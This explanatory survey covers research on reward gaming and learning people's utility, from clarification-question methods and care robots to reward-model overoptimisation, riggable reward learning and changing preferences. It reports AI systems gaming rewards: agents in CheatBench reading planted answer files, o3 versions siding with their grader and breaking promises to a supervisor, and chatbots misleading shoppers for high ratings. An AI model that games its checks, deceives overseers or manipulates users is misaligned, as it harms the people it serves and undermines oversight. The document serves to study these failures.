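As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone asks an assistant when the library opens. The assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they mean today and a 30 percent chance that they mean Saturday. The right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The user loses 0.1 by answering a question from the assistant or correcting its mistake.

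- Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- Answering for today is worth 0.7 if the conversation then ends.
- If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering for today is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97.

So the assistant should ask if it gets only one attempt, and otherwise answer and let the user correct it. REVOIR makes the same comparison using estimates from a language model. In the question-answering tests, the model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions, predicts the user's reply to each one under each interpretation, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply. REVOIR penalizes words beyond a set limit. It asks its best question only if asking has a higher estimated value than acting immediately.

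Other methods ask questions until their uncertainty is low, which can waste the user's time. For example, asking whether the user has a library card may narrow down who they are, but the library's opening hours are the same either way.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model played the user, and a second model scored the final answer against the one the user wanted. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the conversation ended with the first answer.

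| Method | Questions asked | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Ask what reduces uncertainty most, allowing for cost | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| ReAct, which reasons in words and then asks or answers | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, choosing among 20 attempts at each turn | 5.63 | 0.564 |
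| Know the right answer and rephrase it | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is asking fewer questions. With about four questions, it scored 0.544, almost the same as plain ReAct. ReAct with 20 attempts scored higher but used much more computation. The gap was wider with GPT-5.4-mini, where ReAct rarely asked questions and gave worse answers than REVOIR. Longer reasoning didn't help that model, because it mostly used the extra reasoning to work on its answer instead of considering whether to ask a question.

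When users could correct the assistant, REVOIR with the small model reduced the total number of questions and corrections, while the other methods increased it. The method designed to reduce uncertainty as much as possible had a slightly higher best score than REVOIR (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

In a second test, closer to Ruth's kitchen, an assistant in a text-based household prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. When given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 percent, about as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one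 eleventh as many questions.

All these users were language models. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but this comparison doesn't test how long a real person will put up with questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives some evidence on that. Its assistant practised on simulated users with a simple model of impatience and then worked with people. Some of what it had learned carried over, but participants answered fewer of its questions, in a way the impatience model was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

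### A care robot and a teammate

Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, trained simulated robot arms to feed people, help them drink, and wash their arms in bed. An ordinary robot earned reward only for completing the task. But people disliked spills, contact in the wrong places and excessive force, with weights that varied from person to person. The new robot estimated these weights from its record of past interactions, without asking, and added the preferences to its reward. It also learned to predict how the person would move.

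The researchers measured task success and the person's total reward. In the drinking task, success rose from 90 to 100 percent and the person's reward from 344 to 415. In bed bathing, success rose from 15 to 60 percent. For feeding, Qin and colleagues also tested the robot without the part that infers utilities:

| Feeding robot | Person's reward | Penalty for spills | Penalty for excessive force |
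|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts movement only | 118.2 | −2.90 | −4.64 |
| Predicts movement and infers utilities | 118.7 | −0.65 | −0.32 |

The ordinary robot earned the person 109.1, so predicting movement accounts for about 95 percent of the gain in total reward. Inferring utilities improved results on the things people cared about, but these made up a small part of the total. The study doesn't report how close the inferred weights came to the true ones. Both the robot and the person were programs.

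Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, surveyed 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings about what they wanted. In this game, two teams of five fight for control of a map. Besides winning, players wanted to take part in the action and to get a high personal score, moments of glory and resources for their character. More of them voted for the personal score than for winning.

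The researchers first added these four goals to the reward of an AI teammate that already played at the level of the top 1 percent. In simulation, results on these goals improved, but the teammate followed the player for the entire match and won far less often. This comes close to reward gaming, since the teammate was rewarded for being near successes it may have done nothing to bring about.

Their solution was to reward only the *human gain*,

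Δ(s, a) is the player's expected return after the teammate takes action a in state s, minus the player's expected return in s with the original teammate.

If a player would have earned 5 points with the original teammate and also earns 5 with a new one that accompanies them without helping, the gain is zero. If the new teammate's help raises the player's total to 7, the gain is 2. During training, the new teammate also kept its original reward for winning.

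All 30 players then tried both the original and the new teammate. Players preferred the new one despite winning less often with it. Among the stronger half, the average personal score rose from 8.86 to 10.28 and the number of glorious moments per match from 0.53 to 0.87, while the win rate fell from 52 to 46.7 percent. Among the weaker half, the personal score rose from 7.44 to 9.1 and the win rate fell from 34 to 30 percent. If the matches were split evenly, each win rate is based on only 150 matches, so chance alone could explain the drops. But the win rate also fell slightly over 10,000 simulated matches.

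In one match, the original teammate obstructed a player in a small way by competing for a monster that yields resources, and the player lost the monster. In the paired match, the new teammate left the monster alone. Gao and colleagues got this result by measuring the player's goals correctly, but they took four goals from a survey and used the same four for everyone, so the teammate did not learn what any particular player wanted.

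### Rating the advice after seeing the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that, unlike the assistants above, were trained on the opinions of people they could mislead. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which people rate advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences.

In their main experiment, a shopper wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. True utility depends on what the shopper does:

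- Buying nothing gives 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature gives −1.
- Buying a suitable product gives the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough gives 0.8.

A shopper who rates the chatbot right after the conversation can judge the purchase only by beliefs the chatbot has just shaped. If no television has 8K resolution and the chatbot claims that one does, the shopper gives a high rating, although the true utility is −1. In hindsight simulation, a separate *world model* predicts what happens after the purchase. The world model doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so exaggerating can't make the predicted outcome look better. Even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to lie, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

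Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to true utility if the rater is Boltzmann-rational. When the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 without hindsight, about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty.

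For training, a large language model played the shopper, the judge and the world model. The researchers trained the same small model, Llama-2-7B, separately on immediate ratings and on hindsight ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so at least 71 percent of the shoppers must have bought a product without it. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the chatbot's own small model served as the world model, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

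The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, talked with the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
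| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at satisfaction right after the conversation would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. The study is the most direct evidence so far that training on something closer to people's utility reduces reward gaming, because the researchers could calculate true utility and changed only the timing of the feedback. But a language model gave all the feedback used in training, and people tested only the finished chatbots.

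Hindsight helps only when the outcome reveals the mistake. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect a good product that the chatbot had talked them out of buying. Williams and colleagues found that a filter led their booking chatbot to behave this way. Hindsight also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, but Bob, once converted, would approve of his conspiracy theories in hindsight.

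### What a test of gaming needs

The building assistant, REVOIR, the care robot and the Honor of Kings teammate all show that taking account of what people want can make a system more helpful. They provide much less evidence about whether doing so stops a system from gaming its reward, because a system that gains nothing from manipulation or obstruction will seldom learn to do either.

A convincing test needs a true utility that the researchers can calculate but the system can't observe. It also needs a fallible judge, so that feedback can improve while the person becomes worse off. Finally, the system must be able to raise the feedback by influencing or blocking the person. Otherwise, it may have behaved well only because it had no opportunity to behave badly.

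| Study | Known true utility | Fallible judge in training | Way to influence or block the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes, the plan | No | Could get in the way, but gains little under a shared reward |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Yes, the user's hidden intent | No training | Could mislead, but gains nothing |
| Qin and colleagues | Yes, the weighted penalties | No | Physical contact, with little to gain |
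| Gao and colleagues | Partly, the surveyed goals | No | Could take resources that the player wants |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, the purchase | Yes | Could mislead and gain by it, but could not block |

In Shapira and Azaria's cleaning game, an agent could profit at a real person's expense by leaving them the work, but nobody's judgement determined its reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does include judges, using three artificial annotators in an environment whose true cost is known. One annotator gives stable scores close to that cost, one rates certain harmful "trap" states as moderately appealing, and one scores those states erratically. The system avoids states on which the annotators disagree. However, the annotators follow fixed rules, so the system can exploit their mistakes but can't change how they judge or keep them from acting.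 Measuring disagreement would also miss any mistake that all three shared.

The building game could be modified to fill these gaps. The player would rate each house from the outside, where a finished wall can hide a missing floor, and the assistant could wall up a doorway to keep the player out. Researchers could still calculate the true score from the plan, and they could count how many cells the player can reach. They could train one assistant to raise the ratings directly and another to infer the player's utility from those ratings and the player's moves, testing the second with human models that are right or wrong about what the player can see. Unlike AssistanceZero, the second assistant must not receive the true score during training. If it did, fooling the player would earn it no reward, so it would pass the test by design.

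## Can a learned utility be gamed too?

A utility function learned from people's choices is still an estimate, so a system that maximises it is maximising a proxy. The system can exploit errors in a finished reward model, much as the boat exploited the layout of its track. Some of these errors arise because the same behaviour can fit many utility functions, or because the system mistakes people's means for their ends. If the system acts while it is still learning, it can also steer what it learns.

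### What an ungameable proxy would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, whatever path the training takes. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is *gameable* if the system could follow two policies π and π′ such that

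J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is *ungameable*.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen can't be gamed, as long as the robot either definitely cleans each room or definitely doesn't. The robot can only raise its proxy score by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for any loss in the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic can be gamed, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

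Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot switches from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing the other half, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5 while the value to the owner falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, a pair of reward functions is ungameable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same.

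The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is therefore linear in these frequencies under both reward functions, and each has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other, and that change is possible when policies can act at random. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this. Non-trivial ungameable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently.

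The definition is strict because it counts a pair as gameable even if the proxy only slightly misranks two policies, or if training would never find the better policy. Skalse and colleagues note, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly gameable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking that policy before deploying it. Unlike the theorem about incomplete proxies, this one doesn't establish how large the loss is, and experiments are needed to find out how soon problems start.

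### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed to check the true reward far more often than they could ask people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, and used the large one to check whether the language model's answers were improving.

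They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that benefit. The starting policy has a reward of 0. As an example, let α be 1 and β be 0.5.

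| Distance from the starting policy, d | True reward, R(d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The slope is α − β − β ln d, which reaches zero when ln d = 1, so the true reward peaks near d = 2.7. The true reward falls back to zero when ln d = 2, near d = 7.4, and beyond that the training has done more harm than good. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so developers who watched only that score would think training was still helping.

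Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra proxy point then adds half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops. The errors must have had some other structure, perhaps being larger for answers unlike any in the training data.

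Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not game the reward more than a smaller one. It gained less from the training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

These models were from the GPT-3 generation, so the specific numbers are out of date, but the shape of the curve has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not mean much.

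Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 study had not managed to describe cleanly. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The reasoning resembles that for picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(2 ln n), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises ln M from 9.2 to 13.8. By this formula, a hundred times as much data justifies a divergence limit 50 percent larger and raises the gain by about 22 percent. The upper bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so a better-designed reward model can't exceed it.

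In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and √(ln M) accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gain. With noisy comparisons, it accounted for 95 to 96 percent, and ln M fit about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they haven't shown that the √(ln M) rule holds for reinforcement learning.

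The 2024 study used GPT-4's judgements as its true reward, and the other two used those of a large reward model, so none of these results measures a person's utility. The curves show how well a model trained to imitate another model's judgements continues to match them under optimisation. People are less consistent than a fixed model, and the answers they read can change their judgement.

### Choosing which parent to ask

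In the cases so far, the reward model was finished before the optimisation began. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that learns its reward function while pursuing it. The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so a child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points and one who wants to be a doctor gets 1.

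A learning process is *riggable* if the system's policy affects which reward function it can expect to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the world that the system's actions can reveal but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced. The kind of process the child faces depends on what the parents would say.

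| What the parents would say | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The same as each other, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable: either parent reveals the same fact |
| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal chance, independently of each other | Unriggable but influenceable: the choice of parent can change the answer but not its average |
| "Banker" from the mother and "doctor" from the father, as the child knows | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |

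An unriggable learning process can still be gamed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system reverses the reward.

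With riggable learning, a system will even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because her answer brings 10 − 1 = 9 points and the father's brings only 1. Yet asking the father would have scored a point higher, whether the child is judged as a banker or as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a version of this problem in a grid of twelve squares. The robot could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 points per step. Until it asked a parent, it valued each outcome at the average of the two reward functions. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned to go straight for the money without asking. It counted this as 4.9 points (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step), but by either parent's answer its true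 reward was −0.1. By not asking, it kept pursuing an average that neither parent held and that either parent's answer would have replaced.

An assistance game fixes the person's utility before play begins, which in theory rules out gaming it, but this protection depends on how accurately the system models the person.

### An action that creates its own evidence

Armstrong's blog post *Heroin model* shows how the protection can fail. In its example, an AI system can force heroin on a person or leave them alone. If it forces the drug on them, they will desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, they will take moderate steps to avoid it. The system assumes that the person has a fixed utility function and acts rationally on it.

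The system's candidate utility functions include simple ones, such as disliking heroin, and compound ones, such as strongly wanting heroin after a forced dose but mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise. It initially assigns a fairly high probability to heroin being bad for people, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns exactly how people behave in both situations. Only the compound function makes all that behaviour rational. Under this function, satisfying an addict's strong want is worth more than respecting an undosed person's mild aversion, so the system forces heroin on the person.

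The system now predicts people more accurately but serves them less well. Further observation won't correct it, because a sufficiently complicated utility function can make any behaviour look rational. In the right human model, the injection overwrites what the person wants, so the craving afterwards is no evidence about whether to give it. The system has in effect learned the utility the person would have as an addict, and the person will become one only if the system acts on what it has learned.

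A commenter on the post objected that the person never chooses whether the system injects them. So a second compound function, which subtracts 1,000 points whenever the injection happens, predicts the same behaviour, but under it the system should leave the person alone. The system's decision then depends on its starting assumptions and not on anything it observed. Armstrong replied that some rule for putting utility functions on a common scale has to settle the matter, and the thread ended without agreement on one. The objection defeats the claim that such a system *will* force heroin on people, but it also means that no amount of watching people would rule this out.

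### What current models do

Recent evidence shows that gaming is common in systems far more capable than the robot in the grid. In *CHEATBENCH*, a study from the Center for AI Safety, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents tasks in ten categories. Each task made clear that honest work was expected, and in most categories the researchers planted a way to avoid it. For example, an agent might have to work out from a photograph where it was taken, while a file of the coordinates was stored elsewhere on the computer. An agent that came across the clue was counted as cheating only if it tried to read the file.

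Average cheating rates across the categories ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra cheated every time on tedious arithmetic and never on software repairs. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in the next step. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

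Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks. They found fewer of the planted clues and also acted on fewer of those they found. GPT-5 still cheated on 95 percent of the photograph tasks. The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42 percent of the time in its maker's own coding tool and 97 percent in a general-purpose one. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

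CheatBench compares what agents do with what the person setting the task would expect. It doesn't trace the agents' behaviour to anything in their training, so it can't show whose utility they had learned. The reward behind the behaviour could have been a learned model of people's ratings, an automatic check or both.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to that question by examining versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. A model that follows the preferences of its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, usually behaves just like one that follows its users' preferences, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded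 one way of writing Python code while users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers used documents instead of a simpler prompt because models often recognise preferences stated in a prompt as a test.

The versions often sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, and this tendency rose during training, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little. To test honesty, the researchers then had a model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, after which it found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

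| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

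The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, it always correctly identified whom the model was trained to please. The rise during training is therefore probably real, though its strength varied between evaluations. The results cover coding tasks and a model without safety training, so they don't describe the version of o3 released to the public.

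The late version had learned to serve the grader's utility, or what it took to be the grader's utility. Its rate of 9 percent broken promises would have looked excellent in a test where it believed that honesty was rewarded. A grader that judged exactly as users would might make such a model behave well while it was being watched, but wouldn't give it a reason to serve users once it thought no grader was present.

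### Distrusting the learned reward

One remedy is to use several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer at 8, 7 and 1 and another at 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, but a system that compares the lowest scores picks the second. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles and other pessimistic adjustments reduce over-optimisation. They also cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant cases. However, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

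An ensemble also misses any error that all its members share, such as a high score for Ruth's kitchen when the dirty pans are out of sight.

Developers can also keep a system close to behaviour they already know, by penalising divergence from the starting policy or by stopping early. The over-optimisation curve is the best argument for this, and the data formula can help estimate where to stop. But when Gao and colleagues added a divergence penalty, it did no better than stopping early, although they suspected that this depended on their settings. They also warned that a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while divergence stays small, so staying close to the starting policy does not guarantee safety.

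*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a theoretical case for such limits. It considers a system capable enough to fully maximise a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, whether that objective is handwritten or learned from data. Results stay above a safety threshold only if the objective contains at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D grows with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome, and p is the best chance of bringing about any given outcome, averaged over the environments the system might face. If D were 1,000 and p one in a million, the objective would need a billion bits. With less information than the bound requires, the system does worse than one acting at random, which is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

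The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is far from true of people's wants, since someone who wants the electricity to stay on wants it in almost every future. An extension of the theorem lets outcomes in the same group share a value. The bound then depends on how reachable the groups are, so it falls sharply if people's wants divide the future into a few broad groups that a capable system can nearly always reach. The paper argues that realistic groups would not be like that. It also proves that, under a mild condition, an objective with very little information can still do some good if the system optimises it weakly enough. But weak optimisation keeps the system close to familiar behaviour, so it can't deliver much that is new.

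### Updating the reward, or putting it out of reach

A fixed objective is easier to game than one that people keep correcting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that continually updating the objective could reduce risk without giving up capability. People would react to what the system does, and the system would ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The paper leaves the analysis to future work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support the idea with a proof that a person can string together safe steps by revising the proxy. But when Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained chatbots on user ratings, every update reinforced the manipulation. A reward-seeking model may also respond to correction by learning only what graders check for.

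Armstrong and colleagues go further and say that if people can modify a learning process while the system runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Their remedy is to base the reward on something the system can't influence. A system told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Tampering with the envelope achieves nothing if the instruction instead refers to what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the system on.

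They tested this in the grid by giving a second robot the reward the mother would have named if the robot had walked straight to her. The table shows average rewards, treating what the mother says as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot | Robot with the counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
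| Always agree, each answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot wasted steps asking the mother a question whose answer it could already predict. In the third row, it asked the father because he was closer. The comparison makes the remedy look slightly better than it is, because the mother's answer is both the standard of success and what the second robot was built to learn.

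Outside a grid, somebody would have to define "asking" and "mother" precisely in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a large unsolved problem. The system would also need a good human model to work out what people would have said, and the heroin example shows what can go wrong with a bad one. For Ruth, the counterfactual reward would be her opinion of the kitchen in a world where the robot was never switched on, so the robot could not improve it by hiding the pans. But if the robot honestly showed her something about her kitchen that changed her mind, her new view would not affect the reward either.

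## What should a system pursue when people's wants change?

A woman asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show a problem that better learning can't solve. Even if the assistant has learned exactly what she wanted then and exactly what she wants now, it still has to choose which to act on. Assistance games avoid this choice by assuming that she has one utility function that never changes.

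Perhaps she has one lasting utility function that both requests express badly. Carroll and colleagues see two ways of finding it and doubt that either would work. A system could infer it from her inconsistent feedback, but it would need a correct model of her biases, which it can't learn from her behaviour alone. Or someone could put her in a state of mind where she would judge without bias. Philosophers have tried to describe such an ideal judge, and Roderick Firth required that judge to be omniscient.

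### Holding people to their first wants

The simplest rule is to score outcomes by what the person wanted when the system learned their wants. Hibbard's proposal to judge outcomes by people's present values works this way. This rule risks reward lock-in, the incentive that led the Overcooked robot to keep a player away from the onions.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a reward model of one user's current preferences. If the user currently endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. The same problem arises with Bob, the man whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, and later drifted back to his old views by chance, the best policy under those preferences would be to convert him again. Relearning his preferences periodically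 may not help, because a believer will say he wants more of the same.

A system with a fixed target may still change the person it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there against his new wishes. Its plan would be the same however miserable he became, because it counts only the scores he would have given before he became a poet.

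### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose wants can change. The last two columns of the table show the best policy for Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step judges that step | Making people easier to please raises the total | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
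| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything | Earlier objections count for nothing | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | Lock-in, and possibly lasting misery | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would alone, and can still influence them | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
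| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with any change to how their judgements develop forbidden | Rules out good influence too | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now judges the next step only | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers must decide which version is right | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
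| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only the constrained objective and the unanimous one leave both men alone. But under either, the AI trainer also wouldn't nudge Diana, the tired woman, to get off the couch. Her case has the same structure as Bob's, so no formula that uses only rewards and transitions could nudge her without also influencing him. Designers could pick a different objective for each case, but a general assistant or a social media feed can influence people in far too many ways for anyone to sort by hand.

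### Giving every version of the person a veto

The unanimous objective is the most interesting of the eight because it doesn't treat influence as bad in itself. For each version θ of the person, let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected under policy π if that version judged every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest. A language tutor that makes a bored pupil keen on French could pass if the bored pupil also values speaking it enough to make up for the lessons.

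Bob's case shows why so few policies pass. Before his conversion, he scores a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100, so ten steps of inaction are worth 100 to him. A single exposure reduces this to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, and each further exposure lowers the total by another 110. After his conversion, Bob would score ten steps of exposure at +1,000 and ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but these later scores can't offset his earlier ones. Even a policy that exposed him only occasionally, at random, would fail.

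Every version of the person that the system could bring about has this veto, including versions it never brings about. If an assistant could make someone so withdrawn that they hated all company, it wouldn't be allowed to arrange a dinner with friends, because the withdrawn version would object. More capable systems can presumably produce more versions of a person, so they would be allowed to do less. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only option, and suggest that in such cases people should ask whether to build the system at all.

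Unanimity can also permit too much. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. A system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He always falls one short of his target, so he drinks two. This passes the unanimity test, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his own score for each day falls from −1 to −5, since he is now anxious and still missing his target. Each version judges only the amount of water, not whether becoming anxious is bad. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people's rewards cover changes in the rewards themselves.

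### Limits on how a system may change someone

*Constructive Alignment* builds on that idea. It accepts that any system people use for long will influence what they want, and objects that the unanimous rule avoids harm mainly by recommending that the system do nothing. Its alternative is for the system to estimate a person's well-being over the whole interaction and raise that estimate within limits called *meta-preferences*, which govern how the person may be changed. It proposes five:

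- The system must not cause too much conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- At the end of the interaction, the person must not wish too strongly that it had gone differently.
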